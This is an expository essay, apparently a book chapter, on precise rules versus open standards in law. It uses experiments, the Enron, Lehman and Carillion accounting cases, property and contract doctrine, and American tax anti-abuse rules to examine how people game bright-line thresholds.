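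Tax planners often can't be sure they will get a tax saving they hope for, such as a deduction that a court might disallow. Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, studied a similar problem in employment law. They asked 438 Israeli adults to imagine hiring an accountant either as an employee, whom they could supervise closely, or as a contractor paid by output. Some participants also read that hiring a contractor would save money on taxes and benefits. In two versions of the scenario, a court might decide that the accountant was really an employee, which would eliminate the saving. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for hiring an employee.

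| Monthly saving from using a contractor | Own preference for an employee | Preference expected of most others |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 63 | 62 |
| 5,000 shekels, with an unknown chance of losing it in court | 59 | 49 |
| 5,000 shekels, with an 80% chance of losing it in court | 59 | 46 |
| 1,000 shekels, certain | 47 | 41 |

A one-in-five chance of saving 5,000 shekels is worth 1,000 on average, the same as a certain saving of 1,000. Yet only the certain saving significantly changed what people said they would do. Feldman and Lifshitz infer that people tend to set an uncertain legal benefit aside and follow their own preferences. They suggest using vague norms where the law accepts either choice as long as people have genuine reasons for it, as with contractors and many tax transactions.

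The last column gives some reason for doubt, because participants expected most other people to respond to the uncertain savings. Feldman and Lifshitz suggest that people avoid ambiguity less when thinking about someone else's decision. Alternatively, people may give a respectable answer about themselves and a more realistic one about others, in which case the vague law would restrain them less than they claim.

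Vagueness also seemed to work best on people with moderate concern for the employee. In that group, the certain saving reduced the preference for an employee from 60 to 44, while the uncertain savings had no effect. Among those with the least concern, the certain saving reduced it from 56 to 38, and the saving with unknown odds still reduced it to 44. These subgroups were small, and Feldman and Lifshitz sorted people partly by how fair they thought their chosen arrangement was, a judgment the saving may have influenced. Still, the pattern suggests that vagueness does least to restrain people with little concern for those the law protects, who are the people lawmakers worry about most.

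The experimental results mostly fit together if vague laws influence people less than precise ones, whether the law imposes a duty or offers a benefit. People give up less to meet a vague duty and rearrange their affairs less to get a vague benefit. This favours stating duties precisely but leaving some doubt about whether an artificial claim to a benefit will succeed. Appealing to good faith or a social norm may help with people who already want to behave well, but there is less evidence for this. The traffic-light game suggests that bad examples worsen behaviour more than good examples improve it.

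### From volunteers to firms

None of these experiments gave people a precise rule and time to search it for loopholes. In the traffic-light game, the precise rule covered every move a player could make, so a player could only obey it or break it. That design favours precise rules in a way that tax law, for example, does not. The survey about hiring an accountant comes closest to gaming, since an employer could relabel a job to save money. In that survey, the certain benefit attracted more people than the uncertain ones did.

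The small stakes in these experiments make it hard to predict how firms would behave. Someone who moves early for 15 pence, with no risk of punishment, might never risk a fraud charge. But a company with $50 million at stake can pay advisers to spend months looking for an argument that an individual wouldn't think of.

Uncertain benefits probably influence firms more than they influenced Feldman and Lifshitz's participants. An adviser to a company with 500 such workers would calculate that relabelling them saves an average of 500,000 shekels a month, and would be unlikely to ignore that saving just because a court might object. The company would hesitate only if losing in court cost it more than the saving, for instance because of a penalty. Vagueness alone may therefore do little to stop a well-advised firm from planning around the law.

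Self-serving interpretation is more likely to occur in firms as well as among volunteers. Advisers know more law than the volunteers did, but the client pays them and usually hopes for a particular answer. They can also point to competitors who use the same scheme, much as Feldman and Harel's participants chose convenient people to compare themselves with. Expertise may make advisers better at judging what a court will accept, or just better at defending what the client wants. Accounting researchers have looked for both effects in auditors and finance executives.

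## Precise rules and broad principles in accounting after Enron

Accountants use the word "standard" for any official document that sets out how companies should report something, even one made up of precise rules. They call a standard "principles-based" if it leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it, as a legal standard does. Accountants had long argued over how precise these documents should be, and Congress joined the argument after the American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

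### Enron and the 3 per cent test

Enron needed a good credit rating for its trading business, so it looked for ways to borrow without showing the debt. A company normally has to consolidate an entity it controls, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written for Enron's board, explains how a company could avoid this with a special purpose entity, a company or partnership set up for a narrow task. An independent investor had to control the entity, contribute equity worth at least 3 per cent of its assets, and keep that money at risk throughout. A company could therefore sponsor an entity with $97 million of debt and $3 million of outside equity, and report none of the debt. Regulators regarded 3 per cent as a minimum that might not always be enough, but in practice it worked as a bright-line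 rule.

Since 1993 Enron had shared control of an investment partnership called JEDI with California's public pension fund, and had not consolidated it. In 1997 Enron arranged to buy out the fund's share for $383 million and needed a new partner. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form an entity called Chewco. Barclays Bank lent Chewco $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI itself advanced $132 million. The remaining $11.5 million, 3 per cent of the total, had to be equity.

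No outside investor wanted to provide the equity. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million under documents that called the money "certificates" and the interest "yield". This let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity, which was not unusual at the time. But Barclays insisted that $6.6 million in cash go into reserve accounts pledged to its repayment. The money secured by that cash was not at risk, so at most $4.9 million counted as equity, or about 1.3 per cent of Chewco's capital.

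Chewco therefore failed the test, and Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from the start. When it did so in November 2001, it added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and $628 million for 2000.

### Gaming, breach and fraud

If Barclays had not asked for the reserve accounts, Enron could have argued that it had met the 3 per cent test with a bank loan under another name. That would have been gaming, because the test was meant to ensure that an outsider bore a real share of the risk. But with the reserve accounts, Chewco broke the rule itself. An auditor who knew about the accounts could have seen this with arithmetic alone, but Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, said it had not known about them.

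Powers and colleagues could not determine whether Chewco's failure was careless or deliberate, partly because Kopper refused to discuss it. Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million from Enron for their $125,000 investment. In 2002 Kopper pleaded guilty to criminal charges that covered his dealings with Chewco.

Enron's later entities, the Raptors, were closer to gaming the rules. A partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, supplied their outside equity, and the Raptors promised to compensate Enron if its investments lost value. But they would have paid mainly with Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The Raptors provided $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. When Enron's shares and investments both fell, two of the Raptors could not pay. Powers and colleagues thought Enron had designed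 the Raptors to get around accounting rules, and their accounting advisers thought it had also broken some of those rules.

Enron also sold seven assets to Fastow's partnerships near the ends of two quarters in 1999, and later bought back five of them. There was some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the buyers from loss in three of these deals. If so, those three were probably not real sales, and Enron was concealing that.

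Only the gaming of the rules is a reason to make them more open-ended. The remedy for the shortfall at Chewco and any secret promises is auditors who find out the facts and penalties for hiding them. Politicians and commentators often treated all these problems as one failure of detailed rules.

### The official response

Section 108(d) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, gave the Securities and Exchange Commission a year to study whether the United States should adopt principles-based accounting. The SEC staff thought bright lines and exceptions showed "financial engineers" how to avoid a standard's purpose, while very general principles gave accountants too little guidance and made companies hard to compare. They recommended "objectives-oriented" standards, which would state their purpose, allow few exceptions, include enough guidance to be usable and avoid percentage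 tests. They did not regard the international standards, which European listed companies would have to use from 2005, as a model, because they found some full of rules and others too vague.

The main example was mergers. Suppose company A gives shares worth $1,000 for company B, whose accounts show net assets of $400 and a yearly profit of $300. Under the "purchase" method, A records B at $1,000 and writes off the extra $600 over six years, so B adds only $200 a year to A's profit. Under "pooling of interests", A keeps B's old figures and reports the full $300, although the cash is the same under both methods. A merger had to meet 12 criteria to qualify for pooling. One was that the acquirer obtain at least 90 per cent of the other company's shares, so a merger with 89 per cent did not qualify. Companies spent heavily to meet the criteria, and their questions led to more and more guidance.

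The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, ended this in 2001 by requiring the purchase method for nearly all mergers. The change removed the incentive to game the standard without making it vaguer, much as Pakistan's smoothing of its tax notches did.

In 2003 the FASB replaced the 3 per cent test. Most special purpose entities now had to be consolidated by whichever company would bear most of their expected losses or receive most of their expected gains. Enron would probably have had to consolidate Chewco under this rule, however Barclays labelled its money, because Enron had guaranteed Chewco's main loan. But "most" is also a threshold, and banks found a way round it. For example, a bank's vehicle might hold $1 billion in loans and expect to lose $2 million. If an outside investor buys a note that absorbs the first $3 million of losses,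 the investor bears most of the *expected* loss, but the bank may still have to rescue the vehicle if losses are far worse than expected. Many banks had to support such vehicles in the financial crisis. In 2009 the FASB adopted a more open test, under which a company consolidates an entity if it directs the activities that matter most to the entity's results and has a potentially significant stake in them.

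### Why accountants ask for detailed rules

Companies and auditors ask for much of the detail themselves. Katherine Schipper, then a member of the FASB, argued in *Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (2003) that detailed guidance makes companies' accounts easier to compare. The SEC study also cites her concern that less guidance would mean more spending on corrected accounts, enforcement cases and everyday dealings with SEC staff. Companies also lobby in their own interest for exceptions that keep their reported profits steady, and each exception then needs its own guidance. By 2003 the guidance on accounting for derivatives ran to more than 800 pages.

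Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, distinguishes between using accounting standards to guide honest accountants on what to report and using them to restrain those who want to mislead. Precision usually helps with the first. For example, auditors who have to record a loss when it is "probable" disagree about how likely that is, and interpret the word differently in different situations. But too many rules can overwhelm accountants, who then miss the ones that apply.

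Fear of lawsuits is another reason for wanting detailed rules, since a company that follows a precise rule can point to it in court. The SEC staff thought this fear was exaggerated, as long as accountants recorded the reasons for their judgements. *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation*, a study later reported in the magazine CFO, gave the fear more support. It found that companies were less likely to be sued when they had violated rules-based standards than when they had violated more open ones.

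Still, following detailed rules has never fully protected auditors. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of three auditors of Continental Vending, a vending machine maker. Its president had been borrowing its money through an affiliated firm, which owed Continental about $3.5 million and could not repay it. The accounts disclosed that securities backed the debt, but not that most were issued by Continental itself. Eight expert accountants testified that the profession's principles did not require the auditors to disclose more. The court held that this testimony was persuasive but not conclusive evidence of good faith, and that the jury could consider whether the accounts as a whole gave a fair picture. Even if the Raptors had met every technical test, their dependence on Enron's shares would have raised a similar question.

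Under *Simon*, relying on technical compliance is risky when the accounts mislead. But prosecutors have to prove intent, so the case is a weak deterrent against schemes that an adviser could defend as honest.

### What auditors let through

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley asked 253 audit managers and partners about clients who had tried to manage their earnings, that is, to bias the accounts in a direction that suited them. The auditors described 515 attempts. Some clients *structured* a transaction, changing its timing or terms to get the result they wanted, while others relied on a favourable estimate or interpretation. The table shows how often the auditors made the client change the accounts.

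| | Client had not structured the transaction | Client had structured it | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |

A precise standard helped auditors overrule clients who had not planned around it, but it also helped clients who had, because auditors rarely objected that a transaction lacked substance if it met the criteria. Clients seem to have understood this, since structuring transactions made up 23 per cent of the attempts under precise standards and only 7 per cent under imprecise ones.

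Overall, auditors still corrected more of the attempts under precise standards. At these rates, the advantage would disappear only if clients structured about half their transactions. But the survey probably underestimates structuring, because it includes only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, and a well-structured transaction may look like ordinary business.

Imprecise standards give auditors more freedom to follow their own incentives, which can make them stricter or more lenient. Nelson describes an experiment in which auditors interpreted a vague requirement more cautiously for clients who were more likely to involve them in a lawsuit. In another, tax advisers who had to meet a stricter standard interpreted the evidence more generously, much as volunteers in other experiments have interpreted vague norms in their own favour. Nelson therefore recommends combining standards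 too imprecise to offer a safe harbour with vigorous enforcement, and doubts that either would work well alone.

### Leases just under the line

For decades, American accounting had bright-line rules for leases. A company had to record a lease as an asset and a debt if the lease lasted at least 75 per cent of the asset's expected life, or if the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the asset's value. An airline that leased a plane with a 20-year life for 15 years had to report the debt. If it leased the plane for 14 years and 11 months and kept the payments below the 90 per cent threshold, it could leave the debt off its balance sheet. Under the international standard, the test was whether the lease covered the "major part" of the asset's life.

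Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, gave finance executives either a precise or an open standard and asked them to classify a lease that could reasonably have gone either way. Of the 49 who applied the precise standard, 39 per cent put the lease on the balance sheet, compared with 85 per cent of the 47 who applied the open one. The group using the open standard was therefore more cautious and more consistent. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) made executives more cautious only under the precise standard.

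The most likely explanation is that executives feared somebody would later question their judgement. That would fit Craswell and Calfee's result that moderate uncertainty can produce extra care, but the effect depends on who does the questioning. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, found that an open standard restrained managers only if they faced an auditor who cared about principles. According to *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, an experiment presented in 2019, the effect of precision also depends on whether managers' incentives are short-term or long-term.

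The evidence from companies' published accounts is mixed. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (2012) compared similar large companies from 2007 to 2009, 32 using American standards and 32 using international ones. In 2009 the American group recorded an average of 9 per cent of its leases as debt, against 14 per cent for the international group. Ten of the American companies recorded none, as did four of the international ones. The two groups leased about the same amount overall, so the difference probably came from how they structured or classified their leases.

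*The standard-setters' toolkit* examined retail and transport companies in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and found that leaving out bright lines did not materially increase the number of leases on the balance sheet. One possible reason is that accountants often read "major part" with the American threshold of 75 per cent in mind. An open standard does little to prevent gaming if everyone still applies it as a 75 per cent rule.

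In 2016 both the FASB and its international counterpart stopped using this line to decide which debts to show. Their new standards put nearly all leases longer than 12 months on the balance sheet. For companies that rent assets, the international standard no longer distinguishes between the two kinds of lease. The American one keeps the distinction, mainly to decide how companies spread the cost over time, and gives 75 and 90 per cent as a reasonable way to apply it. A company that signs a one-year lease and renews it every year to stay within the new 12-month line has to count any renewal it is reasonably certain to make.

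### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008, exploited another accounting threshold to make its debts look smaller. Banks often borrow through repos, in which they sell bonds and agree to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. A repo counted as a loan if the bank kept effective control of the bonds, which depended partly on whether the cash it received would cover nearly all the cost of replacing them. The official guidance gave 98 per cent as typical. Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 in cash, so the cash covered only about 95 per cent, and it reported the repos as sales rather than loans.

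Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of a quarter, published its balance sheet, and then borrowed again to buy back the bonds. According to Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008 and lowered its reported net leverage, a ratio of assets to equity, from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman paid more than it would have for an ordinary repo. It could not get an American law firm to confirm that the transfers were true sales, so it sent the bonds through London and relied on an English law firm's opinion.

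Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had complied with the accounting standard. He concluded that there was enough evidence to sue some of its executives and its auditor over Lehman's failure to tell investors about the practice. Lehman gamed the threshold with the extra $5 of bonds, but it also told investors that it treated its repos as borrowing, which was misleading regardless of what the threshold allowed. In 2011 the FASB removed the part of the test that Lehman had used.

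### Discretion under pressure

American companies also differ in how much their accounts depend on broad principles, because some kinds of business fall under more detailed rules than others. Folsom, Hribar and colleagues measured this for each company and year in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* (2017). Where companies relied more on principles, their earnings were on average more informative, persisted more from year to year and were more closely related to later cash flows. But managers used the extra discretion to manage earnings when their companies were close to bankruptcy, issuing shares, growing fast or about to miss a prominent target. The average improvement may therefore not help investors when they most need reliable accounts.

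Companies using international standards have had scandals too. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. The case is little evidence for or against either form of standard, because inventing a bank balance violates both.

The British construction company Carillion, which collapsed in 2018, is a better test. A builder has to estimate how an unfinished contract will turn out before it can report a profit on it. Carillion's estimates were optimistic until July 2017, when it wrote off £845 million. It also had banks pay its suppliers early and repaid the banks later, but it listed these debts as "other payables" instead of borrowing. The credit rating agency Moody's thought it had misclassified up to £498 million. No precise test determined when such a debt became a loan, so Carillion did not have to stay below a set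 percentage. In 2023 the international standard-setter required companies to disclose how much they owe under these arrangements, for financial years starting in 2024 or later, but it still left the classification to their judgement.

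## Why property and contract law swing between precision and discretion

After Enron, American accountants replaced a 3 per cent test with another threshold, and later with an open question about who controls an entity. Property and contract law have also moved between rules and standards, often back and forth several times. Carol Rose, an American property scholar, described this pattern in "Crystals and Mud in Property Law" (1988), reprinted in *Property and Persuasion* (1994). She uses "crystals" for rules clear enough for people to know exactly where they stand, and "mud" for open standards, including the vague exceptions that judges add to rules.

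Rose found that lawmakers and private parties kept making clear rules and that courts kept blurring them. This pattern puzzled her because economic theory suggested that the law of land should have become steadily more precise. Harold Demsetz, for example, argued that people define property more sharply as it becomes scarcer and more valuable. When European demand for fur hats made fur-bearing animals scarce, Indian hunters developed property rights in the places where the animals lived.

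### Recording who owns land

Suppose a farmer sells his land to Clara on Tuesday and on Wednesday pretends to sell it again to Brown. Under the old common law, Clara owns it because she bought first, even if Brown could not have known about her purchase. That rule works in a village where everyone hears about every sale, but elsewhere a buyer needs some way to check whether the land has already been sold.

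Henry VIII tried to set up public registration of land transfers in 1536, but his statute covered only some kinds of transfer, and lawyers restructured their clients' deals to avoid it. American colonies, including Massachusetts in 1640, passed broader laws. Read literally, these were what lawyers now call "race" statutes, under which the first buyer to record a deed owns the land. If Clara and Brown buy the same land, and Clara forgets to record her deed but Brown does not, Brown owns it. The advantage is that a buyer only has to search the register.

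Such a rule also rewards people who look for other people's mistakes. In the later nineteenth century, "land cruisers" in Wisconsin searched the records for timberland whose buyers had failed to record their deeds. They paid the previous owner, whose name was still on the register, a nominal price for a second deed. Under a pure race statute, the cruisers would have owned the land, but Wisconsin's courts held that the earlier deed prevailed unless the second buyer was innocent.

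English courts of equity, which could relieve people from the strict common law, had already made a similar exception by the early nineteenth century. Under this exception, a buyer who had notice of an earlier sale could not defeat that sale by recording first. Most American legislatures adopted it too, and Rose counted only Louisiana and North Carolina as still applying the race rule with any rigour.

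Courts extended the exception from what a buyer knew to what he should have found out. In a 1953 Wisconsin case, someone with an unrecorded claim had spread manure on the land. The court held that a later buyer should have asked where the manure came from, and so was not innocent. Buyers now had to inspect the land as well as the register, and to guess which clues a judge would expect them to follow up. Title companies responded by compiling their own records and selling insurance against mistakes, which restored some of the certainty buyers had lost.

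Some places adopted a stricter official system, named after its inventor, Robert Torrens. Officials issue a certificate listing every claim on a property, and unlisted claims are not supposed to count. But lawmakers and courts made exceptions for government liens and fraud. In some places that had long used the system, courts went back to ruling against people who registered a claim when they knew, or should have known, about an earlier unregistered one.

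### Missing a mortgage payment

Early English mortgages enforced deadlines strictly. The borrower transferred his land to the lender and got it back if he repaid the loan on the agreed day. If he was late, he lost the land and whatever he had already paid. The fifteenth-century lawyer Thomas Littleton advised borrowers to specify where and when they would repay. Otherwise, the borrower had to find the lender, who could be anywhere in England, and might lose the land if he failed.

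By the eighteenth century, equity courts regularly gave borrowers more time, sometimes on weak excuses. Lenders tried to avoid this by having borrowers sign away the right to redeem their land, but the US Supreme Court refused to enforce such waivers in 1878. Another way to avoid it was the instalment contract, under which the seller keeps ownership until the buyer has made every payment, so that on paper there is no mortgage. California's courts enforced these contracts strictly in the 1890s, but by 1971 they were treating the contracts as disguised mortgages. The last in that line of cases involved an elderly woman who had stopped paying because she wrongly believed she was being cheated.

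The sums at stake help explain the change. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $1,000 a month for 25 years and misses the last of the 300 payments. Under the contract as written, she loses the house and the $299,000 she has paid, although she owes the seller only $1,000 and some interest.

### The battle of the forms

Contract law had a similarly strict "mirror image" rule, under which a reply that changed any term of an offer was a new offer and not an acceptance. This suited two farmers haggling over a horse, but *Redrafting U.C.C. Section 2-207* (Ostas and Darr, 1996) explains that companies came to do business by exchanging printed forms that nobody read.

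Suppose a factory orders 100 motors on a form that requires a one-year warranty. The seller's acknowledgement repeats the price and quantity, but its small print excludes all warranties. Both companies assume they have a deal. Under the mirror image rule they don't, so either can withdraw if the price of motors moves in its favour. If the seller ships the motors and the factory takes them, the factory has by its conduct accepted the seller's form as a new offer, and it has no warranty. The company that sent the last form therefore gets its terms, an advantage lawyers call the "last shot".

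In *Poel v. Brunswick-Balke-Collender* (1915), a buyer of rubber used the rule to escape the deal after the market price fell. The buyer's own order form had added a requirement that the seller promptly acknowledge the order, so it did not match the seller's offer. But such escapes may have been unusual. According to Ostas and Darr, *Rules, Standards, and the Battle of the Forms* (Baird and Weisberg, 1982) argued that courts seldom applied the rule rigidly enough to let people back out of their bargains.

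Section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code replaced the mirror image rule. A "definite and seasonable expression of acceptance" now makes a contract even if its terms differ from the offer's, unless the sender expressly makes acceptance conditional on the other side's agreement to those terms. Between merchants, additional terms usually become part of the contract unless they are "material". If the forms don't make a contract but the companies act as though they have one, the contract consists of the terms common to both forms, and the Code's general provisions fill the gaps.

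The section stops a company from using a trivial difference to escape a contract, but it is unclear about which term applies when two conflict. Courts have taken three approaches. In the example, some would apply the seller's form because it came last, leaving the factory without a warranty. Others would apply the factory's form because it came first. A third group would strike out both clauses and use the Code's warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes.

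Companies also found wording to exploit in the new section. Adams Drafting's *Drafting for UCC Section 2-207* gives sample clauses, based on real orders and acknowledgements, that follow the section's language closely to block the other side's terms. In *Roto-Lith v. Bartlett* (1962), a federal appeals court held that a seller's exclusion of warranties made its acceptance conditional, and that the buyer agreed to the exclusion by taking the goods. The decision revived the last-shot rule, which the statute was meant to abolish. The same court abandoned the decision in 1997.

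How much companies gain from these clauses is uncertain. Some companies told Daniel Keating, for *Exploring the Battle of the Forms in Action*, that they put favourable terms in their forms only to counteract other companies' forms. Baird (2000) points out in *Commercial Norms and the Fine Art of the Small Con* that Keating's large companies were unlikely to be victims or to admit to being culprits. He also suggests that the law may be working, since companies gain little by writing one-sided terms if most courts strike out conflicting ones. If so, striking out both terms is a fairly simple rule that prevents gaming, and judges developed it from an unclear section.

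Goldberg argues in *The 'Battle of the Forms'* that neither the old rule nor the Code gives companies enough reason to consider the other side's interests when they draft their forms. His "best shot" proposal would have the court choose the fairer of the two forms. A company that demanded too much would then risk losing all its terms, though it would have to predict what a judge would think fair.

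### Harsh losses, hindsight and sharp dealing

Rose gives several connected explanations for the swings. One is that judges dislike forfeitures, which are losses far out of proportion to the mistake that caused them. This explanation fits the property cases best. Clara loses a farm because she forgot to file a deed, and the instalment buyer loses a house over one payment. The explanation fits the cases about contract forms less well. The seller in *Poel* lost a profitable sale, which is an ordinary commercial loss, and a factory left without a warranty still has the motors it bought.

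Sharp dealing explains more of the contract case, since the Code's drafters wanted to stop companies from backing out of deals they had really made. It also fits the land cruisers. Rose adds that a harsh penalty can attract people who hope to collect it. If a seller can keep both the house and the payments, the most profitable buyer may be one who will pay for 20 years and then default. But courts have also granted relief when the other side did nothing underhanded, as they did for the Californian woman who mistakenly thought she was being cheated.

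Rose also emphasises timing. People writing contracts or statutes cannot foresee every mishap and want clear terms, whereas a judge later meets a particular person who is about to lose her home. Rose therefore expects legislatures and private parties to favour crystals, and judges to favour mud. That describes mortgages well over the long run, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Californian judges of the 1890s also saw the consequences of a default and enforced the contracts anyway. Legislatures also wrote the notice exception into many recording laws and enacted section 2-207, and the judges in *Roto-Lith* returned to the stricter result.

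The cases support the view that property rules are softened mainly because they cause disproportionate losses, and that the mirror image rule was replaced mainly because it allowed sharp dealing. Timing helps explain why the pressure returns after each reform. These pressures are probably strongest between strangers. Rose cites Stewart Macaulay's finding that businesspeople who expect to keep working together tend to adjust their deals when something goes wrong, and insist on strict terms mainly against customers they are willing to lose.

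### How rules soften and standards harden

Rose's cases mostly show rules becoming softer. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that standards also harden, so the two tend to become alike in use. Adjudicators make exceptions to rules to avoid bad results, and they divide standards into tests and sub-tests.

His later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* describes how judges soften rules. Under the English "Golden Rule", judges follow a statute's plain meaning unless the result would be absurd. American judges sometimes go further and depart from the wording when following it would defeat the statute's purpose. Because they do this only sometimes, and did not in *Locke*, people who rely on a rule's wording can't be sure whether a court will apply it.

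Standards can harden into rules through precedent, as in Kaplow's solvents example, but adjudicators may also want rules for their own sake. Schauer (2005), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, suggests that people often find a wide choice burdensome and narrow it with rules of their own. Florida's highest court did something like this with "probable cause", the standard police must meet before searching a car. When a trained dog signalled that a car contained drugs, the court required prosecutors to produce a list of evidence about the dog, including records of its past mistakes. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected the list and told judges to consider all the circumstances. Coenen, in *Rules Against Rulification*, examines such commands and how lower courts respond to them. A higher court can keep a standard open this way, but it has to keep watching for new checklists.

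The people governed by a standard also help turn it into more precise rules. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied this in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, a 1991 article on British company accounts. Companies had kept debts off their balance sheets by placing them in entities they controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary, a practice McBarnet and Whelan called "creative compliance". Regulators turned to broader tests based on the economic substance of an arrangement. McBarnet and Whelan warned that companies and their advisers would press for definitions and guidance, on the reasonable-sounding ground that people need to know what the law requires, and that the answers would give them new wording to work around.

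Later events in the United States fit that warning. The standard for companies moving their legal home abroad was at first "substantial business activities", but within ten years it had become a 25 per cent test. Tax rules become more detailed in much the same way when Congress patches them, but here the detail comes from requests for clarity, many of them from honest firms.

Rules and standards do not converge completely. In the lease experiment, finance executives treated the same lease very differently under a percentage test and an open-ended one, and most land sales still depend on what the register shows. But a lawmaker who adopts a standard to prevent gaming cannot assume that it will stay open-ended. An adviser may find little to exploit in a phrase such as "economic substance" in its first year, but ten years later may have rulings, official examples and safe harbours to search for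 gaps.

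## Combining precise rules with a general anti-abuse standard

A lawmaker can also combine the two forms by writing precise rules for ordinary cases and adding an anti-abuse standard, which lets an authority override a rule's literal result when someone uses the rule against its purpose. For example, Ann and Ben used a partnership to swap a warehouse for a cargo ship. With an anti-abuse standard, the rule that lets partners put property in and take it out without paying tax could stay short. The tax authority would use the standard only against people whose partnership disguised a swap.

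Stanley Surrey, a Harvard professor who had run tax policy at the US Treasury, argued for such a backstop in 1969. He thought the tax code would need far more detail if avoiders could win merely by fitting their schemes to the words of provisions "written to govern the everyday world". Weisbach later added that drafters with such a standard don't need to anticipate every transaction that a rule might make popular.

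### The American partnership regulation

The Treasury adopted this design for partnerships in regulation 1.701-2, published in the Federal Register (1995). The regulation applies when a principal purpose of a transaction is to reduce the partners' taxes substantially and the reduction is inconsistent with the intent of partnership tax law. That intent requires a genuine partnership, a substantial business purpose and tax results that match the partners' real economic deal, unless a provision is clearly meant to produce a different result.

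Some commentators objected that saving tax is a principal purpose of every partnership. The Treasury answered that the second trigger protects ordinary planning. In one of its examples, a company whose tax category bars foreign shareholders avoids the ban by forming a partnership with a foreign investor. The regulation allows this because the business is real and each side pays tax on its own share.

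Seven factors help identify abuse, such as a partner who bears almost no risk of loss or who keeps the benefits of property he has supposedly contributed. None creates a presumption. If the triggers are met, the head of the IRS may recast the transaction in whatever way suits the law's intent. He could, for example, ignore Ann and Ben's partnership and tax each of them on a $4 million gain. The regulation has no penalty of its own, though general tax penalties may apply.

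The Treasury argued that attacking schemes one at a time put "a premium on being the first" to use them. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 797* also supported the regulation, finding that neither judge-made doctrines nor attacks on specific transactions had been adequate.

Critics object that the regulation binds only taxpayers. A partner with a real loss that the rules don't let him report cannot ask for the transaction to be recast. This is partly justified because taxpayers choose their transactions after reading the rules and can often choose a different form. But that option helps people with good advisers most, and someone who stumbles into a harsh result gets no relief from the standard.

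### From Gregory v. Helvering to a statute

American judges were overriding the literal results of tax rules long before 1995. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held some shares she wanted to sell. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, moved the shares into it under an exemption for corporate reorganisations, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She then sold the shares and reported a capital gain, which the law taxed less heavily.

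In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court asked whether what the taxpayer had done, apart from her motive of saving tax, was "the thing which the statute intended". It ruled against her, not because she wished to save tax, but because she had set up a company with no business to conduct, which was not what the statute intended.

Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, but they disagreed about whether a transaction needed a real economic effect, a purpose other than tax, or both. In 2010 Congress required both in section 7701(o) of the tax code. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from those effects.

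Congress also attached a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) explains that this is a strict-liability penalty, so neither the taxpayer's intentions nor a lawyer's opinion is a defence. By contrast, KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) describes a property partnership, Otay Project, whose transactions predated the 2010 law. It lost a deduction of more than $700 million but paid no penalty because it had reasonably relied on reputable advisers.

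Even the higher penalty may not deter a company that considers only its average gain or loss. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million in tax. If the IRS defeats it, the company repays the $10 million and owes another $4 million. Leaving aside interest and fees, the scheme is worth trying unless the chance of losing is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent. The chance of losing is the chance that the IRS notices the scheme multiplied by the chance that a court then rejects it.

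### The dispute over relevance

Section 7701(o) applies only when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant" to a transaction, and courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. For 15 years it was unclear whether relevance was a separate test.

In *Patel v. Commissioner* (November 2025), the Tax Court ruled that a court must decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction before applying the doctrine's two-part test. All the court's judges agreed on this point, according to EY (2026). The case concerned a Texas eye surgeon whose businesses had bought insurance from "micro-captives", small insurers that a business or its owner controls. The business deducts the premiums, and the insurer owes no tax on them. The court found the doctrine relevant, and the arrangement failed both parts of the test. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms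 codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) adds that a taxpayer must disclose a transaction when filing the return to qualify for the lower penalty. In May 2026 the court imposed the 40 per cent penalty on another micro-captive owner, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026).

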